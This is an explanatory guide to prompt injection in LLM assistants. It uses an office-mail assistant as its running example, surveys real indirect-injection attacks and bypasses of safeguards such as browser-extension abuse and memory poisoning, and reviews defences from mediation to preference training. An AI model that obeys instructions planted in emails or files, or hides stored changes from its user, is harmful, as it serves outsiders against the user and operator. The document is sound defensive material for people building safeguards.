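# Prompt injection and how to enforce guardrails consistently across prompts, retrieval and outputs

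## How prompt injection works and why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. An attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user or the operator (whoever runs the application). The attacker may type the text into a chat box or put it in an email, web page or shared document that the software fetches. The harm depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that only answers questions might give a slanted answer, while an assistant with full access to someone's mailbox might send private files to a stranger. Operators try to prevent this with guardrails, which are checks or constraints outside the model's own training that block, change or limit the software's inputs, outputs and actions.

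### The parts of an assistant

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are short chunks, often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

The surrounding software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds. The model's context window is the longest sequence it can process at once. Apart from what the model learned in training, all the information it uses for a reply has to be in that window, including the earlier turns of the conversation, which the software includes again for each new reply.

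Operators steer the model with a system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the sequence that is usually hidden from users. It might state the assistant's purpose, the tone to take and the requests to refuse.

To be of much use in an office, the model also needs information that wasn't in its training data. A retrieval pipeline stores documents, finds the ones relevant to a question and inserts them into the prompt, an arrangement usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Since a model can only produce text, it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for the software around it to do something, such as send a message. The model writes the name of a tool and the details to use, and ordinary code carries out the request. An agent is a system that runs this process in a loop, feeding each result back into the sequence so that the model can produce the next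 step.

### One harmless request

Suppose Priya, who manages building works, uses an AI office assistant that can summarise incoming mail, search her company's shared files and send mail. She asks it to summarise her new mail and, if anyone wants to know when the site visit is, to look up the date and reply.

The application joins her request to the system prompt, where the operator has described the assistant's job and listed its tools. The model continues this text with a tool call for unread messages. Ordinary code then opens the mailbox, finds four messages and pastes them into the sequence below Priya's request. One is from Tom, a contractor, who asks for the date of the visit. The model makes a second tool call to search the shared files. The retrieval pipeline compares the search terms with its stored passages and inserts the closest matches into the sequence, including a line from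 a project plan that gives the date as 14 May. The model then writes a summary for Priya and makes one last tool call, a short email giving Tom the date, which the code sends.

The request has passed through five kinds of stage in the application where a program can check text or an action: the user prompt, the tool result, retrieval, the output and the action itself.

In the final sequence, the operator wrote the system prompt, Priya wrote the request, four outsiders wrote the emails, and any number of colleagues may have edited the project plan. The emails and the plan are untrusted text, which means text that someone other than the operator or the current user could have written or altered. Untrusted text can contain legitimate requests. Tom's email contained one, and the assistant was right to act on it because Priya had asked it to. An assistant also has to recognise requests in emails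 to summarise them well. Tom's request differs from an attack because someone with the authority to instruct the assistant wanted it carried out, and the wording alone does not show that.

Suppose a fifth email had arrived overnight containing an instruction, not visible on Priya's screen, to send some of the firm's contracts to an outside address. The same code that fetched Tom's question would fetch this instruction and paste it into the same sequence, and the assistant already has the tools to carry it out.

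### Who attacks whom

That fifth email is an indirect prompt injection, one that arrives in content the system fetches. The attacker is an outsider, and the victims are Priya, who only asked for a summary, and her employer. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, stresses that these attacks exploit the tools' normal practice of taking in large amounts of untrusted content.

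In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and the operator is the target. For example, a user gives a shop's customer-service bot instructions that displace the shop's own, and the bot reveals its system prompt or does a job the shop never meant to pay for. A jailbreak also comes from the user, who tries to make the model break its operator's or developer's rules, typically to get material that the developer trained it to refuse. One message can be both, and many writers use the terms interchangeably. Google, in an April 2026 post on its security blog, describes direct injection as a user who "jailbreaks" a chatbot. Distinguishing indirect injection from both is useful when building safeguards because the attacker can gain new access. An employee who jailbreaks the office assistant can mostly misuse only the access he already had, unless the operator has given the assistant more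 access than its users have. An outsider whose email succeeds gains Priya's access, which he did not have before.

Indirect prompt injection entered the research literature in February 2023 with *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023). Greshake and colleagues observed that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They argued that an attacker could also plant instructions wherever a model was likely to retrieve them, and so affect other people's systems without direct access to them. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built on GPT-4. In one demonstration, web page text that was invisible to human visitors affected the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar when it read the page. They also worried that an email assistant that both reads and sends mail could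 pass an injection from one victim to the next.

Greshake and colleagues also described an attack that is hard to classify by channel. A user copies a passage from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot along with a question. The injection then arrives in the user prompt, although the user did not write it. OWASP, a nonprofit that maintains widely used lists of software security risks, defines prompt injection to include unintentional cases, so a document can inject a prompt even if nobody meant it to.

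*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates indirect prompt injection with an example from recruitment. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate hides text in his CV that instructs the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV when opening the file, but the model receives the hidden text too and may follow it. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond being able to submit a CV.

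### Why there is no equivalent of the parameterised query

The name "prompt injection" has misled people by inviting a comparison with SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack on databases. People who know SQL injection will assume that prompt injection has a similar cure. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". The same month, a Twitter user asked whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model were open to something like SQL injection, which the user called "prompt-injection". The programmer Simon Willison popularized the term that September.

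Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. A careless site builds each query by inserting a visitor's text directly into a command, such as one to find the customer whose name the visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The site sends the database a command with an empty slot, the database works out the command's structure, and the visitor's text then goes into the slot purely as a value to compare or store. The database can no longer read that text as a command, so it treats a fragment of SQL as a name that matches no customer. This guarantee covers every possible input and doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

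Now look at the model's side of the comparison. Write s for the system prompt, u for the user's request and d for the fetched documents. The application joins them end to end, and the model computes

P(next token | s, u, d)

over the joined sequence. The commas are in the notation only. Developers can put markers between the parts, and model makers do train their models to give the system prompt more weight than a document, but the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and training makes some continuations less probable without ruling any out. Nor could one simply stop d from influencing what comes next. A summary that did not depend on the email would not be a summary of it. The same influence that lets the model report what Tom wants also lets a hidden line in another email raise the probability of a tool call that Priya never asked for.

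David C writes that inside a language model there is neither data nor instruction, only ever the "next token". Developers can train models to prioritise instructions, mark which part of the prompt is data, or try to detect injections before they reach the model. He regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. They can make a successful attack less likely, but none of them guarantees the separation that a parameterised query does, and he thinks it very possible that nothing ever will.

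David C instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with high privileges that can be induced to use them on behalf of someone with fewer. The office assistant fits the description well, since it can open the firm's files and send mail in Priya's name, and the stranger who wrote to her can do neither. An ordinary confused deputy results from a programming mistake that can be found and corrected, but he calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because its confusion comes from how it works. The practical aim for anyone building such a system is therefore to reduce how often the model goes wrong and how much damage it can do when it does, rather than to fix the flaw itself. Some uses may be too risky to run at all.

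This diagnosis is an argument from how the models work, so David C says only that the flaw "may" never be fully mitigated. It is also consistent with the fact that models get the distinction right most of the time. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and Acharya (2026) collected injections that people had placed on real websites and ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, each of which had to summarise a web page containing one. The models followed the planted instruction in at most 8% of trials, a peak that came from smaller models given the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, so that a heading or a comment was still recognisable, the figure fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

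Rates like these are poor for a security boundary because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred copies of one email will tend to fail together, but an attacker can vary them. The trials by Khodayari and colleagues also don't set an upper limit on the success rate, because most of the texts they tested came from a few stock templates and nobody had tuned them against the models in the trial. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker against a parameterised query, because the database always treats the parameters as data.

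Companies that sell such assistants seem to accept the point. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, discusses a product much like Priya's assistant and says that indirect injection can't be solved once and then left alone. David C worries about timing. By his account, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when a great many websites already used databases and few were protected. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that period. Safer defaults became normal only after about a decade of breaches, and companies are now building language models into most of their applications without a comparable default to adopt.

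### How far criminals use it

For several years, nearly all published examples of prompt injection came from researchers. That was no longer true by the end of 2026, although the evidence is patchy and most of the counted cases are not crimes.

The best counts of prompt injections come from the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, and checked the matches largely by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. Site operators had placed four out of five of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, often for defensive reasons. In the full collection, about 4,000 injections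 were meant to protect content from AI systems and about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, while about 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation.

Google scanned several versions of the same archive and reported similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions from AI search tools and notices meant to keep AI agents away. Only a few injections were designed to steal data, and these were crude. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both studies started from lists of known phrases, so they will have missed anything worded in an unfamiliar way. Neither had access to private mailboxes, where an office assistant does much of its reading.

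Tools sold on criminal forums may be an early sign of future attacks. In July 2026 Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described some that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages already containing injections, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint called the tools experimental and suggested, plausibly, that most criminals had not yet adopted them because deceiving people still works very well. As a real-world example, it cited a scam page that Unit 42 had found earlier that year, which contained text meant to make an automated ad reviewer approve it.

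Reports of actual attacks became more frequent after that. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In September, *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a hacking group that had put an injection inside a malicious script. The injection targeted security analysts, who increasingly use language models to examine suspicious code.

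Two cases from October closely resemble the example of Priya's inbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 7 October the email security company Barracuda described a phishing message with one lure for the human reader and another, hidden, for the assistant that summarises the mail. If the person overlooked the message, the hidden text could lead the assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. This can do harm without any tool call if the user believes the summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

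On 22 October another email security company, Sublime Security, observed a run of fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes them as looking like ordinary invoice fraud, with an impersonated executive and an expiring discount, but also containing invisible instructions for any AI agent that might handle the email. The sender loses little by adding these instructions, because if no assistant reads the message, or the assistant ignores the hidden text, the invoice still reaches a person who might pay it.

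## Map the stages and write down what must never happen

Priya's firm can't rely on the model to ignore a hidden instruction, so it has to decide in advance which outcomes it will not accept and where ordinary code could prevent them. First, the firm lists every source of text and who can write to it, then every action and the worst it could do. Next, it turns the worst outcomes into rules that someone can test. Finally, it marks the stages where a check has enough information to apply each rule.

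OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the entries on the two lists "sources" and "sinks". A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both, so the firm is looking for paths from a source to a sink.

### Sources of text

For Priya's assistant, the list starts with the system prompt, which only the operator's staff can edit, and Priya's own requests, which may contain passages she has pasted from elsewhere. Incoming mail is next. Anyone who knows her address can send it, and the sender controls the display name, subject line and attachment names as well as the body. Colleagues and a contractor with a guest account can edit the shared files. Some of those files came from outside, such as a quotation that someone saved from an email.

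A few sources are easy to overlook. Priya's sent folder is full of other people's words because replies usually quote the message they answer. The model also reads a short description of each tool to learn what the tool does, and whoever maintains the tool can change that description. If the firm adds a long-term memory, that is another source. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) analyses an office mail assistant much like Priya's and notes that such agents store an interaction as a summary, as extracted facts or word for word, depending on their design. An outsider's text can then outlast the session in which the assistant read it.

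The list should also include people who never write to Priya. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes seven kinds of attacker by what each can reach. Besides users and people who write outside content, the seven include insiders with access to prompts and logs, and people who can tamper with a model or plug-in before the operator installs it.

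### Actions and the worst they could do

To estimate the damage, David C suggests supposing that the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools and asking what the worst result would be. With Priya's mail tool, the attacker could send a stranger any file she can open, or write to the accounts department in her name and ask for a payment. The search tool sends nothing out of the firm by itself, but it can bring confidential text into the context window.

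Displaying a reply belongs on the list too. If the application shows images from the web, loading one sends a request to an outside server, and the address in that request can carry data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) includes image loading and links that the user clicks among the many ways stolen information can get out.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends looking for the most serious effect an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If Priya must approve every email to an outsider, the assistant can only draft one. But her approval doesn't undo the search that put a contract into the context window, and the contract might still get out another way. The guide also warns against treating access as permission. In its example, an agent that processes invoices detects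 that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may both be within its payment limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a contract.

### Rules that someone can test

"The assistant must resist manipulation" is useless as a rule, because two people reading the same log could disagree about whether the assistant had broken it. OpenAI's guide asks testers to confirm that untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions. That is closer, but the tester still has to know which content and which actions. For Priya's assistant the firm might write:

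1. Text from an outside sender never chooses the recipient of a message.
2. Nothing from the shared files goes to an outside address unless Priya asked for that item to go there.
3. The assistant never retrieves a file that Priya could not open herself.
4. Nothing the assistant displays loads content from outside the firm.
5. A summary never presents a message as genuine on the strength of assurances in the message itself.

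Tom's email shows why the wording needs care. The assistant has to reply to him, and his address arrived with his message. Rule 1 allows this if Priya's request covers anyone who asks about the visit and the code takes the address from the mail server's record of the sender. It forbids sending the reply to some other address that the body of the email supplies. (The sender's address can itself be false, so the firm also needs its mail server's usual checks for forgery.)

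Each rule needs at least two tests, one where the assistant must refuse and one where it must go ahead. For rule 2, these could be the fifth email's demand for contracts and Tom's question about the date. Without the second test, an assistant that never sent any mail would pass.

The rules also differ in how firmly software can enforce them. Ordinary code can compare an address with a list, look up a file permission or block an outside image. For rule 2, it can hold back attachments until Priya confirms them, but deciding whether a sentence in an email reveals something from a file takes judgement. Rule 5, which is aimed at cases like the October phishing message that Barracuda described, also takes judgement. A person or a second model has to make these judgements, and either can be wrong.

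### What a check can see at each stage

The table follows Priya's request through the five stages. It assumes the simplest kind of check, which receives only what passes through its own stage.

| Stage | What a check can see | What it cannot see | Use for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Priya's request to summarise her mail and answer questions about the visit | The emails and files, which the application has not fetched yet; whether Priya wrote a passage or pasted it | Records what she asked for, which rules 1 and 2 depend on |
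| Tool result | The emails, their senders and any text that Priya's screen does not show | Which requests Priya wants carried out; what the model will do after reading them | Records which text and addresses came from outsiders, for rules 1 and 5 |
| Retrieval | The search terms, the matching passages and the permissions on each file | Who wrote a particular line, unless the pipeline keeps that history; where the passage will go next | Enforces rule 3; records which text came from the files, for rule 2 |
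| Output | The finished summary, with any links and images | The emails behind it, and so whether the summary is faithful to them | Enforces rule 4; can flag suspicious wording for rule 5 |
| Action | The tool, the recipient, the text and any attachments | Why the model made the call; where it got the address | Can enforce rules 1 and 2 if it also receives the earlier records |

The application has to enforce rules 1 and 2 at the stage in the last row, because that is the only stage with both the email and its recipient before the message goes out. The tool call alone isn't enough for this check, since an address looks the same whether Priya typed it or a stranger did. The application therefore has to carry information forward from the earlier stages, for instance in origin labels, which are records kept outside the model of where each piece of text came from.

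A check designed for one stage may also do poorly at another. Llama Guard, a family of small models from Meta, judges whether prompts and replies fall into a harmful category. *AgentTrust* (2026) observes that its verdict on a command to erase a disk will depend on the surrounding text, not on the command being irreversible. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a check on tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. Priya's assistant can act only through its few tools, so it declares everything it does. If the firm added a tool that runs programs, the check would cover the call that starts a program but not necessarily the network connections the program then opens.

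### Why a rule holds at one stage and fails at another

Suppose Priya asks the assistant to send an agenda to "the usual people". A check on her prompt has no addresses to examine, and a check on the outgoing message can't determine whether its three addresses belong to the people she meant, because it doesn't have her request. Both checks work as designed, but neither can apply the rule because each covers only part of the exchange.

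Two checks can also receive the same text in different forms. A computer can store the last letter of "Café" as a single character or as an e followed by an accent, and the two look identical on screen. If the firm has a confidential project called Café and its mail filter searches for only one version, text containing the other gets through, and the model can still read it. A similar problem arises when a filter checks the plain-text copy of an email and the model receives the formatted one. Natanzi and Tang note that attackers may change the script, formatting, word boundaries or language of a text to get it past a filter without changing its meaning.

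Sometimes the policies themselves differ. Tom has a guest account, so the file system treats him as a member of the project, while the mail system treats him as an outsider. The assistant can share a site drawing with him through a folder but can't email it to him. This happens because nobody has settled who counts as an outsider, not because either system has malfunctioned. Thresholds can differ too. Many filters score how suspicious a text is, and the firm might block prompts that score above 0.5 but documents only above 0.9. A sentence scoring 0.7 would then be blocked if Priya typed it but allowed if it came from a file.

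Text may also enter by a route that has no check. If the firm filters Priya's email and later connects her calendar without extending the filter to it, Tom's invitation to the site visit reaches the model unchecked. Good test results on one route are weak evidence about another, even for the same model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker generated in chat, but that failure rates were higher in tests where attacks arrived through tools and external content.

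The hardest failures to notice occur when text checked for one use is later put to another. Before going on holiday, Tom writes that Priya should send everything to his colleague Ana. A check passes this as harmless, which it is in a summary of the day's mail. If the assistant also stores it as a fact about Tom, it may still be sending his documents to Ana months after he is back. This breaks rule 1, because the check tested whether the sentence was safe to summarise and the application later used it to choose a recipient.

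### Complete mediation

Complete mediation would close several of these gaps. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The principle applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed since, as in the small example of Tom's holiday message.

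For an agent, complete mediation means that the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor, which is code that allows or refuses each request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes this in its security proofs. The monitor decides one request at a time, so an application that issues several tool calls at once must put them in order first. The paper also assumes that untrusted text enters the context window only after the monitor has allowed the read. Software satisfies both assumptions if it carries out every call and fetch itself and checks each one beforehand. According to the paper, its assumptions fail when retrieval carries memory from one session to the next, or when the agent runs a browser that the monitor doesn't control.

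Those exceptions matter because mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states this condition explicitly and says the agent includes the model, the code that drives it and any process that either one starts. For Priya's assistant, a firm could check every call to the mail tool, but mediation would still be incomplete if the application's display loads images from external servers.

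Complete mediation guarantees that a check takes place, but the check may still give the wrong answer. As *Kairos* argues, whether an action is authorised often depends on where information came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

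### Four routes without a check

Over about ten days in July 2026, four research teams reported weaknesses in AI agents. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that these weaknesses share a pattern, and each does involve a route that lacked a check.

Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in a user's browser, waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but never verified that the click came from the user. Some of these tasks read the user's mail, documents or calendar. Manifold Security found that another installed extension could supply the click. In May Anthropic had responded to an earlier flaw by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that this restricted what callers could ask for, but the system still couldn't reliably identify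 who was making a request. By default the user still had to approve a task in a dialog box, according to The Hacker News (2026), but the task ran silently for users who had turned that approval off.

In the second report, the unguarded route was memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) used 108 test cases to study whether a single email could make a personal agent store a false fact or preference, not mention it in its reply to the user, and behave differently later. The results suggest that routine handling of outside content can lastingly compromise an agent with persistent memory. A check on the reply can't catch this, because the reply doesn't mention what the agent stored. The application needs to check what the agent writes to memory, and check again when the agent uses it.

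Connectors, which let an assistant work in other companies' applications, can change after a firm has approved them. PromptArmor tracked Claude's and ChatGPT's connectors for six weeks and reports in *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* that, on average, one connector somewhere in the two collections changed every nine minutes, for example by gaining a new tool, wider permissions or the ability to write data. Not all of these changes are dangerous, but an approval can't cover tools that were added after it was given.

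The remaining report dealt with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A check on prompts, documents or emails doesn't cover the weights, so the operator has to control where its model files come from. Natanzi and Tang list digitally signed files as one defence against such tampering.

### Two quick tests for a dangerous design

Two rules of thumb from 2025 let a firm spot many dangerous designs before it has finished a full map.

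In June of that year Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Priya's assistant has all three, as would most assistants useful for office mail. Willison advises removing one of them rather than depending on a filter that stops 95% of attacks.

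The easiest capability to remove is usually the ability to send data out. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering many ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode that limits outbound network requests. In a 2026 post tagged "lethal-trifecta", Willison welcomed it because the limits don't depend on an AI system's judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect the accuracy of answers in this mode.

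The trifecta covers only the theft of data, a limit that Willison himself pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An agent can do damage without sending anything to the attacker, for instance by deleting files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tries to cover such cases. Within one session, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
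- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant, and the same choices apply to Priya's. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could have no access to private data, which removes B and most of its usefulness. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, with a person checking drafts to anyone else, which restricts C.

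Willison liked the rule but soon added an objection to his post, *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram labels the combination of A and C as safe, which he says is wrong because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. The trusted-recipient option also leaves room for such harm. It would keep the contracts inside the firm, but it would not stop the agent from sending the accounts department a false payment request in Priya's name. Mail from trusted senders may also be unsafe, because colleagues forward mail from outsiders. A new session gives the agent a clean start only if no memory carries over from the last one.

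Human approval, the rule's fallback, may be weaker than it sounds. Meta concedes that a user might blindly confirm a warning. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid participants using its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reported in August 2026 that only 13.6% of participants refused it. Anthropic's automatic alternative would have blocked 89% of these commands. Paid testers had less to lose than people working on their own files, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but the refusal rate is low enough to make routine approval a poor sole defence.

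That alternative, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, uses a classifier to check each tool call and block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, and an Anthropic employee suggested the announcement could have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that within weeks the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past the mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

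David C recommends the stricter principle that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The idea came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. It would prevent the theft of the contracts, because the stranger who wrote the fifth email has no access to them. But if Tom's guest account doesn't let him open the project plan, the assistant could no longer open it after reading his email, and Priya would have to look up the date herself.

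## Train and prompt the model to give retrieved text no authority

Priya gets less help from the assistant if the firm reduces its privileges whenever it reads a stranger's email. The firm would need fewer such limits if the model reliably treated emails and files as material to work on, not as instructions. Developers can change the prompt so that untrusted text looks different from instructions, or train the model to respond to it differently. Any firm can rewrite its own prompts, but training is mostly up to the companies that make the models. A firm that runs an open model can train it further itself.

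### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

The simplest method puts markers, called delimiters, around each email and adds a line to the system prompt that says nothing between them is an instruction. This adds only a few tokens. But the markers are ordinary text, so an attacker can imitate them to make part of his email appear to be outside the markers. The application can make that harder by choosing new random markers for every request.

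In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez, Hall and colleagues (2024) tested delimiters and two stronger variants, calling all three "spotlighting". In datamarking, the application replaces every space in the email with an unusual character, and the system prompt explains that text marked this way is data. Tom's question would reach the model as "When^is^the^site^visit?" Imitating an end marker no longer helps an attacker much, because his own words all carry the mark. In encoding, the application converts the whole email into a scheme such as Base64, which writes any text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Nothing in the email resembles an instruction until the model decodes it to summarise it. In static tests on GPT models of the time, Hines and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%.

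The stronger variants use more tokens. Datamarking can also damage content in which spaces matter, such as code. Base64 makes a text a third longer in characters, and the number of tokens grows by more than that because common words no longer have tokens of their own. Weaker models also make mistakes when decoding it, which Priya would see as a wrong date or a garbled name.

Developers also repeat the user's task after the untrusted text, so that Priya's request appears above and below her emails. The reminder is easy to add, and it helps most when a planted instruction tries to replace the task. It helps less when the model can follow the planted instruction and still complete the task. For example, the model might give Priya a good summary and also send out the contracts.

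All these methods depend on an explanation that is itself only text in the prompt, and the model follows it only as far as it was trained to. Adaptive tests have since broken such defences far more often than early static tests did.

### Teaching an order of authority

An instruction hierarchy ranks sources of text by how much authority each has. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) names four sources: system messages (which may contain safety rules), the developer's guidance for the product, the user's requests, and material from the web. The model's developer trains it to prioritize the most trusted source when they conflict. Emails and files belong at the bottom of the hierarchy, with no authority of their own.

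Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues (2024) describe how to train this behavior in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They changed the training examples but kept the input format, since chat models already mark which part comes from the system, the user or a tool. For instructions that agree, they split one request into pieces, put the pieces at different levels and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. An example built on Priya's inbox would include the fifth email's demand for contracts, and the target would be the summary the model would have written without that demand.

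The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better, including some kinds missing from its training. It also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. An office assistant would have this problem daily, because ordinary mail is full of requests. Tom's email has no authority of its own, but Priya gave it some when she asked the assistant to answer anyone who wanted the date. The training examples therefore need cases like Tom's, or the model will learn never to act on anything in an email. Even then, the ranking can't settle every case. If Priya had written "deal with whatever's in my inbox", her instruction would arguably cover almost any stranger's request, and it would be hard to call it an error if the model acted on one.

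Ignoring planted text completely can also be wrong. *SecFid*, a project hosted by the University of Illinois, gives the example of a model translating customer reviews into Spanish. One review contains a sentence addressed to whoever is processing the text. The model could obey the sentence, translate it like the rest, or leave it out. A measure of attack success counts only obeying as a failure, so a model that silently drops the sentence gets the same score as one that translates the whole review.

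The 2024 training method may encourage this kind of omission, because the target answer in a conflict is one written without the planted sentence. That would be a loss in a summary of Priya's mail, since she would want to know if someone had sent her a message with hidden instructions for her assistant.

### Separate inputs and trained preferences

StruQ, short for "structured queries", borrows more directly from the parameterised query. Chen, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2024) describe it in *StruQ*. The application passes the instruction and the data as two separate inputs. A small program in front of the model marks them with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so that an outsider can't forge the boundary. The model still has to learn what the boundary means. For that, Chen and colleagues took ordinary training examples, each with an instruction *I*,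 some data *D* and a correct answer *y*, and added a planted instruction *J* to the data in some of them. Training then minimises

−log P(*y* | *I*, *D* + *J*)

where *y* still answers *I* alone. The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability in spite of *J*.

The filter's guarantee covers only the reserved tokens. Both inputs then go into one sequence, and whether *J* affects the answer depends on what the model has learned. In the original tests, StruQ stopped nearly all hand-written attacks, but attacks that a program had optimised against the model got through much more often. The method also needs access to the model's weights and an application that can separate instructions from data. This separation is easy for a program that summarises one document at a time, but harder in a long conversation, where Priya may paste a passage from an email and ask about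 it in the same message.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two inputs and adds an example of what the model should not do. Each training item contains a prompt *x* with a planted instruction, a preferred answer *y₊* that responds to the user, and a rejected answer *y₋* that responds to the planted instruction. No one has to label these by hand. A program can take two ordinary examples, insert the instruction from one into the data of the other, and use the two existing answers. Training then minimises

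−log σ( β log [P(*y₊*|*x*) / P₀(*y₊*|*x*)] − β log [P(*y₋*|*x*) / P₀(*y₋*|*x*)] )

Here P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, taken before this training, assigns to the answer, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β at 0.1, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. Unlike StruQ, which rewards only the right answer, this loss also pushes down the probability of the answer the attacker wants.

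Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues report attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in the training data, and little change in how useful the model is. The method requires a further round of training, during which the frozen copy has to supply its probabilities. Here too, attacks succeeded much more often in later adaptive tests. The model learned its preference from a finite set of planted instructions, and an attacker can look for one that the set did not prepare it for.

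### GPT-Red, an automated attacker used in training

A fixed set of example attacks becomes less useful as the model learns it. OpenAI has tried to keep the examples hard by training another model to produce them. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal attacking model that learned by self-play, in which the attacker and defenders trained against each other at the same time.

Each practice scenario has a legitimate task for the defender, a place where GPT-Red may write and a definition of a successful attack. GPT-Red might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It writes an injection, observes the response and tries again. Reinforcement learning rewards GPT-Red for causing a valid failure. It rewards the defenders for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so a defender can't do well by refusing to work. As the defenders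 improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

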